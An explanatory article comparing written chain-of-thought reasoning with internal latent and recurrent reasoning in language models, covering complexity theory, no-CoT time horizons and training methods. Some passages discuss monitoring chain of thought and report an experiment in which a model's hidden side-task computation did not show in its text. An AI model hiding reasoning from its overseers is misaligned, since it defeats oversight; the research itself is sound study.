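# Externalised and internalised reasoning in AI systems, compared on auditability, speed and adaptivity

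## Where an AI system's reasoning and knowledge can sit

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, produce text one small piece at a time. In externalised reasoning, the model works through a problem by recording its intermediate steps outside the network, as text, notes or calls to other software (tool calls), and reading them back in to continue. In internalised reasoning, the steps happen inside the network, using procedures learned in training, and the model produces no text before the answer. Most current systems do some of each. The balance affects how quickly an answer arrives and how far anyone can check it. A related choice is where the system keeps its knowledge, which affects how hard the system is to correct when the facts change.

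### From question to answer

Software first cuts a language model's input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer below, and the top layer produces a prediction of the next token. The largest current models probably have around 100 layers, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an explanatory essay published by Astral Codex Ten in September 2026.

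A model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights, also called parameters, determine how the model responds, and a 30-billion-parameter model has about 30 billion of them. Training sets these numbers, and they stay the same until someone trains the model again. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes each input. Nobody can read activations the way they read a sentence, and interpretability, the research field that tries to decode them, is still young.

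One run through the layers is a forward pass, and it normally yields one token. The model adds that token to its input and starts the next pass, so a 20-token answer takes 20 successive passes. Everything the model can draw on during a pass, apart from its weights, has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Instructions, documents and the model's own output so far all share this space. This limit used to be a serious constraint. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) used a model that had a window of 1,024 tokens and could write at most 512 of them. In one experiment they could score only 212 of 500 test problems because the correct working for the others was too long.

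The same paper explains why a model would need to write anything down. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one before the next token. The number of layers limits the model's serial depth, which is the longest chain of computations, each depending on the one before, that it can do before it must write a token. In an ordinary model, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write an intermediate result, read it back and carry on.

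Nye and colleagues called the space for these intermediate results a scratchpad. In their example, the model adds 29 and 57 column by column. It writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and then the answer, 86. Because the carry is written down, the model doesn't have to keep it in its activations. They also expected that forcing each intermediate state into a definite token would prevent some of the small numerical errors that can build up when a network passes vectors to itself over many steps.

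Such text is now more commonly called chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes for itself before its answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a chain of thought, which is simply a sequence, from a scratchpad, which is a managed workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse. Most recent writing does not make this distinction.

### Two questions that people run together

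Where an AI system's reasoning steps happen and where its knowledge is stored are separate questions, though discussions of "internal" and "external" AI often mix them up. The steps can be written out as text or stay in the model's activations. The knowledge can be in the weights or in external notes, meaning files, memory entries or retrieved documents that persist outside the model and that people can edit without training it. Any combination is possible. For example, a model can write pages of reasoning about rules it memorised in training, or apply a rulebook placed in its context window without writing out any reasoning.

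The 2021 scratchpad experiments cover all four combinations, although the paper does not present them that way. Nye and colleagues ran two tasks, each with and without a scratchpad. In the addition task, the prompt contained only two numbers, so the procedure for adding them had to come from the weights. In the program task, the prompt contained a short Python program and an input, and the model had to predict the output. The program supplied the rule as text, and a different program could replace it without training.

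| | Rule in the weights | Rule supplied as text |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in activations | A model trained on sums and their answers only | A model that reads a program and states its output directly |
| Steps in text | A model trained to write out each digit and carry | A model that reads a program and writes the variables after each line |

A program becomes an external note when an office keeps it in a file and software copies it into the prompt when needed. A program that exists only in a prompt is not yet an external note, because a prompt lasts for one request. The model does the same work in both cases.

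The four systems did not work equally well. On sums of up to eight digits, models above a certain size succeeded with the scratchpad, while those without it failed even at a billion parameters, the largest size in the addition test. On simple synthetic programs, a fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model (one given further training on a smaller set of data) got 20% right directly and 41.5% right with a written trace. Without fine-tuning, and with three worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 11% and 26.5%. The 26.5% is less reliable, because the researchers relaxed the scoring after the model kept giving the output variable the wrong name; under the original scoring it was close to zero. When the training data was only 374 human-written programming problems, the scratchpad version did worse than the direct one, getting 5% right instead of 10%. These models are old and weak, so their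 scores are weak evidence of what current ones need, but the results do establish that the two choices are separate.

Neither division is exact. A model that reads a Python program or an English rulebook from its prompt still relies on its weights to understand the language. Every written step is also the product of a forward pass, so some computation always goes unrecorded. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a long, fluent chain of thought can have little of it.

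### More computation without more text

An ordinary forward pass is the simplest place for unwritten reasoning steps, but engineers have found ways to fit more in. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by the direction in which the extra computation runs.

Some methods extend the model's internal reasoning along the sequence. The model produces a series of intermediate "thoughts", as in a chain of thought, but each one is a vector instead of words. This is latent reasoning in the narrow sense. In Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), for example, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first layer, in the place where the next token would have gone.

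Other methods extend the computation through the layers. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times within one forward pass. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives an openly documented example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends its input through one stack of 22 layers twice, giving it 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22. Such a model still writes tokens in the usual way and can still write a chain of thought. The repeated passes increase its serial depth before each token, so it may need to write out less of its reasoning.

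### A short history

Written reasoning spread first. Nye and colleagues published the scratchpad in late 2021, chiefly as a format to train models on. In 2022 Wei and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues credit with the chain-of-thought approach, got models to reason step by step in ordinary language through prompting alone. OpenAI then trained models to reason this way. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the first results that convinced the company to mid-2023, and its first reasoning model, o1, came out in September 2024. Reasoning models routinely write long chains of thought, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* credits the technique with solving problems that earlier models could not. At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent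 depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the report likened the design to one that Geiping and colleagues had introduced the year before.

That report should be read with caution because it rested on one anonymous source, according to Hashim (2026) in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. Pachocki did not deny it, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model, which would leave Astra still dependent on written steps for hard problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no architectural reason. Some later coverage treats recurrence in Astra as settled fact, including Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*.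 Kahn also describes looped models as producing no readable text except the final answer, which is too strong for Astra. According to Understanding AI, Astra often answers easy problems directly but still writes a chain of thought for harder ones, though a shorter one. OpenAI has since unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after dropping an intermediate version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

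### A claims office with two designs

In a hypothetical example, an office uses a 30-billion-parameter model to decide 100,000 claims a day. One rule in its rulebook changes each week, such as a filing deadline or the list of documents a claimant must attach. The office is choosing between two designs. All the numbers are assumptions.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rules sit | Documents outside the model | The weights, after training on the rules |
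| Where the steps happen | Written text | Activations |
| Tokens read per claim | 500 of claim and 6,000 of retrieved rules | 500 of claim |
| Tokens written per claim | 800 of reasoning and 20 of decision | 20 of decision |

Designs A and B differ on both questions, which makes the comparison realistic but a little hard to interpret. If B is faster, the reason may be that it doesn't write out its reasoning, that it doesn't retrieve the rulebook, or both. The office could also mix the designs, either by retrieving the 6,000 tokens of rules and having the model write only the decision, or by training the rules into the weights and having the model write out its reasoning. If the office's only complaint is outdated rules, it doesn't need to have the model write 800 tokens of reasoning on every claim.

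Four criteria matter in choosing between the designs. Inspectability is how much a person can find out afterwards about how the system reached a decision. Researchers call the measurable version monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect a given property of a system's behaviour from what they can see. When a claimant disputes a refusal under Design A, the office can look up which rules the model had in its context window and what it wrote about them. Under Design B, the office has only the claim, the decision and a set of activations that nobody can simply read. Support for the written record is wide. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, calls reasoning in human language a "unique opportunity" for safety, while conceding that readers will still miss some misbehaviour.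 OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise holds that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. However, a record doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because a scratchpad preserves intermediate results without checking that each one follows from the last, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* notes.

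Latency is the time between the arrival of a claim and the decision. Because a model writes its tokens one after another, latency depends heavily on the length of the output, and Design A writes 820 tokens where Design B writes 20. Chen and colleagues point out that many tokens in a chain of thought, such as "so" and "the", are there for the grammar and add little to the reasoning, so some of Design A's extra output takes time without helping the decision. Reading 6,000 tokens of rules takes time too, so latency depends partly on where the knowledge sits.

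The cost of retraining is what the office spends each time it changes the weights, including computation and the staff who prepare the examples and test the result. The office pays this whenever a rule changes in Design B, but in Design A only when it wants the model itself to behave differently, for instance to read claims more accurately.

A cheap update can still be slow, so a system's ability to keep pace with change needs a separate measure from the cost of updating it. The useful measure is release lag, the time between a change in the world and the updated system going into use. For Design A, the lag covers editing a document, checking the edit and making sure the search software finds the new version. For Design B, it covers preparing examples, training, testing and deployment. If one rule changes each week, a lag of seven days or more would leave the office always at least one rule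 behind.

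## Finding out whether a task needs written steps

The claims office would like to skip the written reasoning if the model can decide claims correctly without it. Whether the model can do so depends on how many steps of a decision have to happen in order. Checking that a form has a signature and checking that it arrived on time are independent, so a model can do both at once. But if the deadline depends on the type of claim, and the type depends on a definition in another rule, each lookup has to wait for the one before. Theorists have worked out roughly which problems fit into a single forward pass, but for a particular model and task, forbidding the reasoning text and measuring how far accuracy drops is a better guide.

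### Why layers limit the number of dependent steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer processes every token of the input at the same time. An operation called attention lets the computation at each token use information from earlier tokens. Although the work within a layer happens in parallel, only layers 11 and later can use a result from layer 10. Serial depth therefore depends on the number of layers, and a longer input doesn't increase it.

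Each written token gives the model another pass through all its layers, starting from the result it just wrote. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems that transformers can solve without chain of thought in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of fixed depth, where the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input size and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. Like transformers, these circuits are wide and shallow.

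### What different numbers of written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what a transformer gains as the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. Ignoring constant factors, for Design A's input of 6,500 tokens, a logarithmic number of steps would be about 13, a linear number about 6,500 and a quadratic number about 42 million.

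A logarithmic number of written steps adds little or nothing. A linear number lets the model keep track of a situation that changes with every item it reads, such as the positions of five cups during a long series of swaps. A polynomial number (n², n³ or another fixed power) lets it solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a tractable problem.

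| Written steps | What the model can solve | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ only | TC⁰ |
| About log n | No known gain | L, which later work lowered to TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages | Context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | All of P | P |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. L contains the problems that need only logarithmic memory, context-sensitive languages need at most linear memory, and P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Between these cases a general rule holds. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps, then

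$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n).$$

The left side means that a transformer can match a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing one token per machine step. The right side means that the transformer cannot solve a problem that needs much more memory than t(n).

The proof of the left side shows what the written tokens are for. To imitate a machine with a fixed number of states, the model writes the current state as a token. On the next pass, it uses attention to fetch the next input symbol, combines it with that state, and writes the new state. To imitate a full Turing machine, the model records in each token what changed on the machine's tape, then reconstructs the part of the tape it needs from these records.

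These constructions assume slightly idealised transformers. For example, attention splits its weight evenly among the best matches, and the step that rescales activations between layers is more flexible than the standard one. The ceilings hold without those idealisations. But the conclusion that a model *needs* written steps also rests on unproved conjectures, which most theorists accept. For the cups, the conjecture is that TC⁰ is smaller than a neighbouring class called NC¹.

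### Sixteen cross-references, written or unwritten

Suppose a rule in the office's rulebook refers to another rule, which refers to another, and the answer is at the end of a chain of 16 such pointers. A model that reasons in writing looks up the first reference, writes down the number of the rule it reaches, and repeats the process from there. It needs 16 written lookups, each of which depends on the one before.

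Pointer doubling is a shorter route inside the network. In each round, every rule in the book copies the pointer of the rule it points to, so its own pointer reaches twice as far ahead. The pointers reach two places ahead after the first round, four after the second, eight after the third and 16 after the fourth. If $g_r(i)$ is the rule to which rule i points after r rounds, then $g_{r+1}(i) = g_r(g_r(i))$. Four rounds replace 16 lookups, and 10 rounds would cover a chain of 1,024.

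Doubling takes more lookups in total. In a book of 200 rules, four rounds take 800 lookups, although the 200 in each round happen at once. Doubling works only because the references don't change, so the model can trace the second half of the chain before it knows where the first half ends. If each lookup changed the references that followed, the shortcut would not work in general. A network may also need several layers to carry out one round.

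In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) used this kind of doubling to prove that a transformer that repeats a block of layers about log n times can recognise every regular language and can decide whether a path joins two points in a network (graph connectivity). With the same number of written steps instead of loops, a transformer stays inside TC⁰ and, if the usual conjectures hold, can do neither. In their solution to graph connectivity, each repeat doubles the length of the paths the model can detect. The model uses 17 opening layers, two layers that it repeats log₂ n times, and one closing layer. For 128 points, that makes 17 + 14 + 1 = 32 layers.

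The same result applies to ordinary models without loops, because any fixed number of repetitions can be laid out as a fixed stack of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for a network of 2.1 billion points. However, their construction needs n³ blank padding tokens as working space for a network of n points. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and roughly 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 2.1 billion-point figure has no practical meaning.

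Looping also has limits. A logarithmic number of loops cannot solve the hardest problems in the complexity class P unless P equals another class, NC. One of these problems is Horn satisfiability, which means deciding whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent. A claims rulebook consists largely of such rules. A polynomial number of written steps would be enough to check its consistency, but if the rulebook is small, a fixed stack of layers may also be enough.

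### Parallel work against random sampling

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) found one advantage each for chain of thought and latent reasoning, so latent reasoning is not better at everything, even if loops need fewer rounds than writing needs steps. The paper compares chain of thought with looped transformers and with Coconut, the method that feeds vectors back to the model in place of words.

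A problem can be represented as a diagram of small calculations, with arrows from each calculation to those that use its result. The diagram's size is the number of calculations, and its depth is the longest chain of arrows. Chain of thought can work through the diagram one calculation at a time, in a number of steps proportional to its size. Latent reasoning can do all the calculations at the same level together, in a number of iterations proportional to its depth. For instance, a decision that combines 64 independent checks in pairs needs 63 calculations to combine them but has a depth of only six.

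Latent reasoning with (log n)ᵏ iterations can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems in the class TCᵏ, which is like TC⁰ except that circuit depth may grow as (log n)ᵏ. Chain of thought with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If the two classes differ, as most theorists expect, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful on these problems for the same number of iterations.

Chain of thought has an advantage over latent reasoning in approximate counting, such as estimating how many ways there are to satisfy a set of conditions. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can write out random trials, check them and use the share that succeed to estimate the count. Xu and Sato define latent reasoning as having no randomness between one output token and the next. They prove that, for some counts, chain of thought can produce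 an estimate to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time and latent reasoning cannot. The proof assumes that randomised methods can efficiently approximate some counts that deterministic methods can't. Chain of thought has the same advantage in drawing random samples from a set of solutions.

Both results depend on generous assumptions. Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length, and they let the latent model grow wider as the problem grows. An office, however, buys one model of fixed size. They also count one loop as one written token, although a loop recomputes the whole sequence. The counting result would not apply to a latent model that received random numbers as input.

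Their experiments with small trained models agree with the parallel part of the theory. On sequences of 64 operations that had to be combined in order, a looped model reached 100% accuracy with six loops, while chain of thought needed 32 steps. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for 64 written steps. The result was less clear for edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another, where eight loops reached 90.7% and 64 written steps reached 94.8%.

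### From theorems to trained models

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't mean that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal note this about their own results. Their upper bounds apply to every model, trained or not, but their constructions don't show that a model will learn to use written steps well. How to train a looped model to use its extra depth is a separate problem.

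On one task, at least, training did come close to the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, much like the cups. They recorded the longest sequence each model could track with at least 95% accuracy, and kept the best of several training runs. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. Widening the network helped little, as doubling the width of a six-layer model let it track only about seven more items.

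The theorems also apply to inputs that grow without limit, and they require a correct answer every time. A claims office has inputs of roughly constant length and tolerates some errors. Its model may succeed using shortcuts that no theorem covers, or fail on a short chain for reasons unrelated to depth, such as misreading a rule. The classes above therefore can't tell us whether a given model needs to write 800 tokens about a given claim.

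### Running the task with the reasoning forbidden

To find out, the office can take 1,000 past claims whose correct outcomes it knows and run each twice, once with written reasoning and once without. Both runs should include the 6,000 tokens of rules, because otherwise the test would also measure how well the model remembers the rulebook. With 1,000 claims and accuracy near 90%, chance can move each accuracy figure by about two percentage points either way, so a one-point gap is only weak evidence that written reasoning makes a difference.

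Stopping a model from reasoning takes some care. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a report on such tests of OpenAI's flagship model, the researchers ended their instruction with "Emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply and stop." They also set the model's reasoning effort to low and confirmed that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens. This last check is important because some services generate reasoning that the customer never sees.

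The average difference in accuracy with and without written steps can hide the claims where those steps matter. The office should sort the claims by how many rules a clerk must apply in sequence. If accuracy without written steps is high on one-rule claims but much lower on five-rule claims, while accuracy with them stays level, the model probably can't do enough steps in sequence without writing them down. If both fall together, the cause is more likely something that writing doesn't fix. The result applies only to the current model, since further training can sometimes teach it to do the steps internally.

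### How long a task can be without written steps

The no-CoT time horizon turns this test into a single number, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing without writing reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated it for models released from 2019 to April 2026. The Astra report reuses most of that study's test suite: 31 benchmarks that call for a one-token answer and six that call for a longer one. They cover mathematics, science, puzzles, programming, hidden messages and sabotage detection, among other things.

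The researchers estimate how long each problem takes a person and adjust the model's scores so that guessing counts for nothing. They then fit a logistic curve, giving each benchmark equal weight. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where h is the 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.5, *Think Fast* put h at 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Its median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

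In September 2026 *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites a 30-minute estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, which used only mathematics problems. Even 8 minutes would be ahead of the forecast for 2028.

The estimate is rough because Astra had saturated much of the suite: it made too few mistakes to show where its limit was. It scored at least 98% on 10 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. The fitted curve was almost flat, with 80% success at one minute and 50% at two and a half hours, and the interval stretched from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite. To get a usable figure, the researchers added 10 imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one. The horizon fell to 19 minutes. When they removed the saturated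 benchmarks instead, it fell to about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out the tasks that Astra does best.

A reader objected that the imaginary failures contradict the curve fitted to the real data. The researchers replied that the curve is not very informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku (31%). It is reasonable to think that Astra would fail a 96-hour task without writing anything. But the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, and the median estimate ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours depending on how many there are and how long their tasks take.

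The horizons for individual benchmarks are lower. Among the 16 that gave a usable figure, they ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes. The appendix recommends comparing that median with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes, but this would also be misleading. It would suggest no progress, when the median again leaves out the benchmarks that Astra has mastered. The raw scores are better evidence of improvement. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average across all 37. On a lookup task much like the chain of cross-references, with chains of up to 10 links, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. Greater serial depth would explain such a jump, but better training might too, so the scores do not establish whether Astra uses recurrent depth.

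Contamination could inflate any of these figures. If a benchmark's answers were in the training data, a model can recall them and appear to have worked through the steps internally. All 37 benchmarks are public, and the fitting method does not correct for memorised answers. The office can largely avoid this problem by testing on its own claims, preferably ones it decided after the model's training ended.

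Succeeding half the time is also a poor standard for deciding claims. With the imaginary benchmarks included, Astra's horizon at 80% success was only 1.5 minutes. Extending the same curve to 95% gives about five seconds, although the fit is too uncertain to give a precise figure so far from its midpoint. A 30-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean the office can safely remove the reasoning from a 30-minute claim. Longer horizons also matter for oversight because they leave more room for planning that no one can read.

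### Computation hidden behind meaningless text

Another complication of the no-text test is that a model may do better when given extra tokens to process, even meaningless ones. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested this on 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They told each model to answer immediately, showed it 10 solved examples and, in one condition, inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. These filler tokens were the same for every question, so they carried no information about the solution.

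Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Several other models gained on only one task, and some gained on neither. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, far more than the 13-point maximum reported in the paper's abstract. However, the researchers could not insert filler directly into that model's replies, and they warn that selection effects may have distorted its result.

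They also gave Opus 4.5 a second, hidden task. It had to multiply two numbers but reply "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd. Filler raised its success on those cases from 33.5% to 44.5%, without making its other multiplications less accurate. In two harder conditions, filler gave no significant improvement. The model was following instructions in an artificial exercise, which is very different from deceiving a monitor in real use. Still, part of the calculation that determined its answer did not appear in the text.

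It isn't clear that the models use the filler as space for working. In one multiplication experiment with the openly available model Qwen3-235B, the benefit persisted even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. Some of the gain must therefore come from another effect, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention. Theory also suggests a limit to what filler can do. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial number of padding tokens, so filler adds room for parallel work without lengthening the chain of dependent steps. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that filler helps much less than a real chain of thought on the same problems.

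A single run without text may therefore understate what the claims office's model can do unaided. In the time-horizon work, adding 500 counting tokens to the question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. If similar filler closes most of the gap between the office's two runs, the reasoning text helps more by adding length than by supplying usable intermediate results. If the gap remains, the model probably needs the content of its reasoning text.

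## Training a model to do the steps internally

If the test shows that the claims office's model is less accurate without written steps, more training may teach it to do some of them internally. Researchers have tried training on answers alone, gradually deleting the written steps, replacing them with vectors, and running the same layers several times. The early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are weak by current standards, but newer methods build on them. In each comparison on mathematics word problems, the usual benchmark, the best model that wrote out its steps scored higher than the models that worked internally.

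### Training on answers alone

The simplest method is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-70B-chat, a 70-billion-parameter model, as both teacher and student. The model worked through each question in writing, usually several times, and the researchers kept the most common answer. This filters out many of the wrong answers, so nobody has to supply correct ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers, without the working, so that at run time it answers straight away.

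The method did best on joining the last letters of given words, a task that needs little serial reasoning. The model got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question in writing. After fine-tuning on only 200 examples, it got 98.0% right without writing anything first. Since it far outscored the method it had learned from, it must have gained something other than the written steps. Fine-tuning on its own direct answers, filtered by the same kind of vote, raised the score to 69.5%, so practice at the task accounts for much of the improvement.

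On a task about whether a coin ends up heads after a series of flips, the distilled model scored 75.7%, compared with 77.2% when it used written rephrasing and 56.1% before distillation. A model can do this task by counting the flips instead of following the coin through each one, because the result depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. A model distilled to judge which of two replies is better wrote four tokens and agreed with people more often than the written procedure did.

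It failed on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems in which each calculation often depends on the result of the one before. Yu and colleagues trained on 7,461 questions and answers and got poor accuracy at every setting they tried. Only 56.8% of the answers in their training data were correct, which probably contributed. But better data doesn't seem to be enough. In *INTACT*, Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Llama-3.1-8B on the answers from a set of 385,000 similar problems. It scored 26.5% on GSM8K, compared with 74.2% when the training data included short written steps.

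For the claims office, training on past decisions alone would therefore suit checks that the model can do in parallel, but it is much less likely to work where one rule depends on another.

More recent work has raised scores on harder problems, though it is unclear whether the models now do the steps internally. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), a model learned from a copy of itself that had its "thinking" mode switched on. With thinking off, the model's average on three mathematics contests rose from 21.8% to between 50.8% and 55.7%, compared with 67.7% for the original model with thinking on. Switching off this mode may remove only the separate reasoning section, leaving the model free to write out working in its answer. An office that tried this method would have to count the tokens in the replies to know what it had saved.

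A model trained to do the steps internally can still keep the ability to write them out. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes training on a mixture of full reasoning and answers alone. An instruction in the prompt then tells the model which to produce.

### Deleting the working a few tokens at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) start with a model that already writes correct working, then shorten the working in its training examples, a method they call stepwise internalisation. To multiply 12 by 34, for instance, the model adds 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. The researchers reverse the digits of every number, so 48 becomes "8 4", 360 "0 6 3" and 408 "8 0 4". This makes the steps easier to predict.

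| Stage | What the model learns to write after "2 1 × 4 3 =" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

At stage 1 the model no longer writes the first 8, but it still needs that digit for the answer, so it has to work it out in its activations. Each later stage adds a little more to what it must do internally. If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of working and y is the answer, then after the deletion of s tokens the training minimises

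$$-\log P(y, z_{s+1},\dots,z_m \mid x).$$

Once s reaches m, the training target is just the answer, as in answer-only training. By then, however, the weights already contain most of a procedure for getting the answer, whereas a model trained only on answers has to learn one from scratch.

The starting point made a very large difference to GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers. When multiplying two nine-digit numbers, the model got 0% of answers right after answer-only training and 100% when it wrote out its working. After stepwise internalisation it got 99% without writing any of the 246 tokens of working. An earlier paper, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a second network to predict the activations of a model that wrote its steps. According to Deng and colleagues, that method reached only 10% on five-digit numbers, where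 stepwise internalisation reached 95%.

Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens because multiplication needs far fewer serial steps than its written working uses. The partial products don't depend on one another, and multiplication belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that wide, shallow circuits can solve. However, GPT-2 Small couldn't internalise all the working for 11-digit numbers. With part of the working deleted, it still kept more than 70% accuracy.

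Word problems were harder to internalise. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored 51% after internalisation, compared with 68% with written steps and 38% after answer-only training. Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored higher with written steps, at 74%, but only 31% after internalisation, just above its 28% after answer-only training. A model's accuracy with written steps is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy without them. Internalisation also saved few tokens, because the written steps in this data are bare arithmetic with a median length of 24 tokens.

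Removing Design A's 800 tokens of reasoning per claim would take much longer. In their multiplication experiments, Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data). At that rate, deleting 246 tokens takes about 31 epochs and deleting 800 takes 100.

### Replacing words with vectors

Stepwise internalisation leaves the model with only its ordinary layers to work in. Coconut replaces the missing text with some extra passes through the model, feeding the vector from the last layer back in as the next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained it in stages much like those of Deng and colleagues. They started with written solutions, replaced the first step with one or two vectors, then replaced the second step too, and so on. The training scores only the remaining text,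 so a vector can contain anything that helps the model predict what follows.

At run time, the software inserts a marker after the question, and the model produces a fixed number of vectors. A second marker switches it back to words for the answer. With a GPT-2 model on GSM8K, this took an average of 8.2 positions in the sequence, six of them vectors, compared with 25.0 tokens for written reasoning. Accuracy was 34.1%, against 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with answer-only training.

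Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA using 14.2 positions, compared with 77.5% using 49.4 positions for written reasoning. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus". Hao and colleagues suggest that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. When they made the model continue in words after a vector, it spread its probabilities over several candidates.

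The Coconut paper's control experiments weaken that explanation. When the same gradual training used identical "pause" tokens, which carry no intermediate result, in place of the vectors, the model scored 96.6% on ProsQA. Stepwise internalisation, which puts nothing in place of the deleted text, scored 98.2%. Gradual training therefore explains most of the gain on these puzzles. The vectors seem to matter more on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 34.1%, 10 percentage points above the pause-token version.

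Later methods gave the vectors more guidance. *CODI* (2025) trains one model on two tasks at once, solving problems in writing (the teacher task) and solving them with vectors (the student task). Its training loss has three parts,

$$L = a\,L_{\text{words}} + b\,L_{\text{vectors}} + c\,L_{\text{match}}.$$

The first two terms reward success at each task. The third pulls the student's activations at a key token towards the teacher's, which gives the model a target for its internal state as well as its answer. The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts. At run time the model uses only the vectors.

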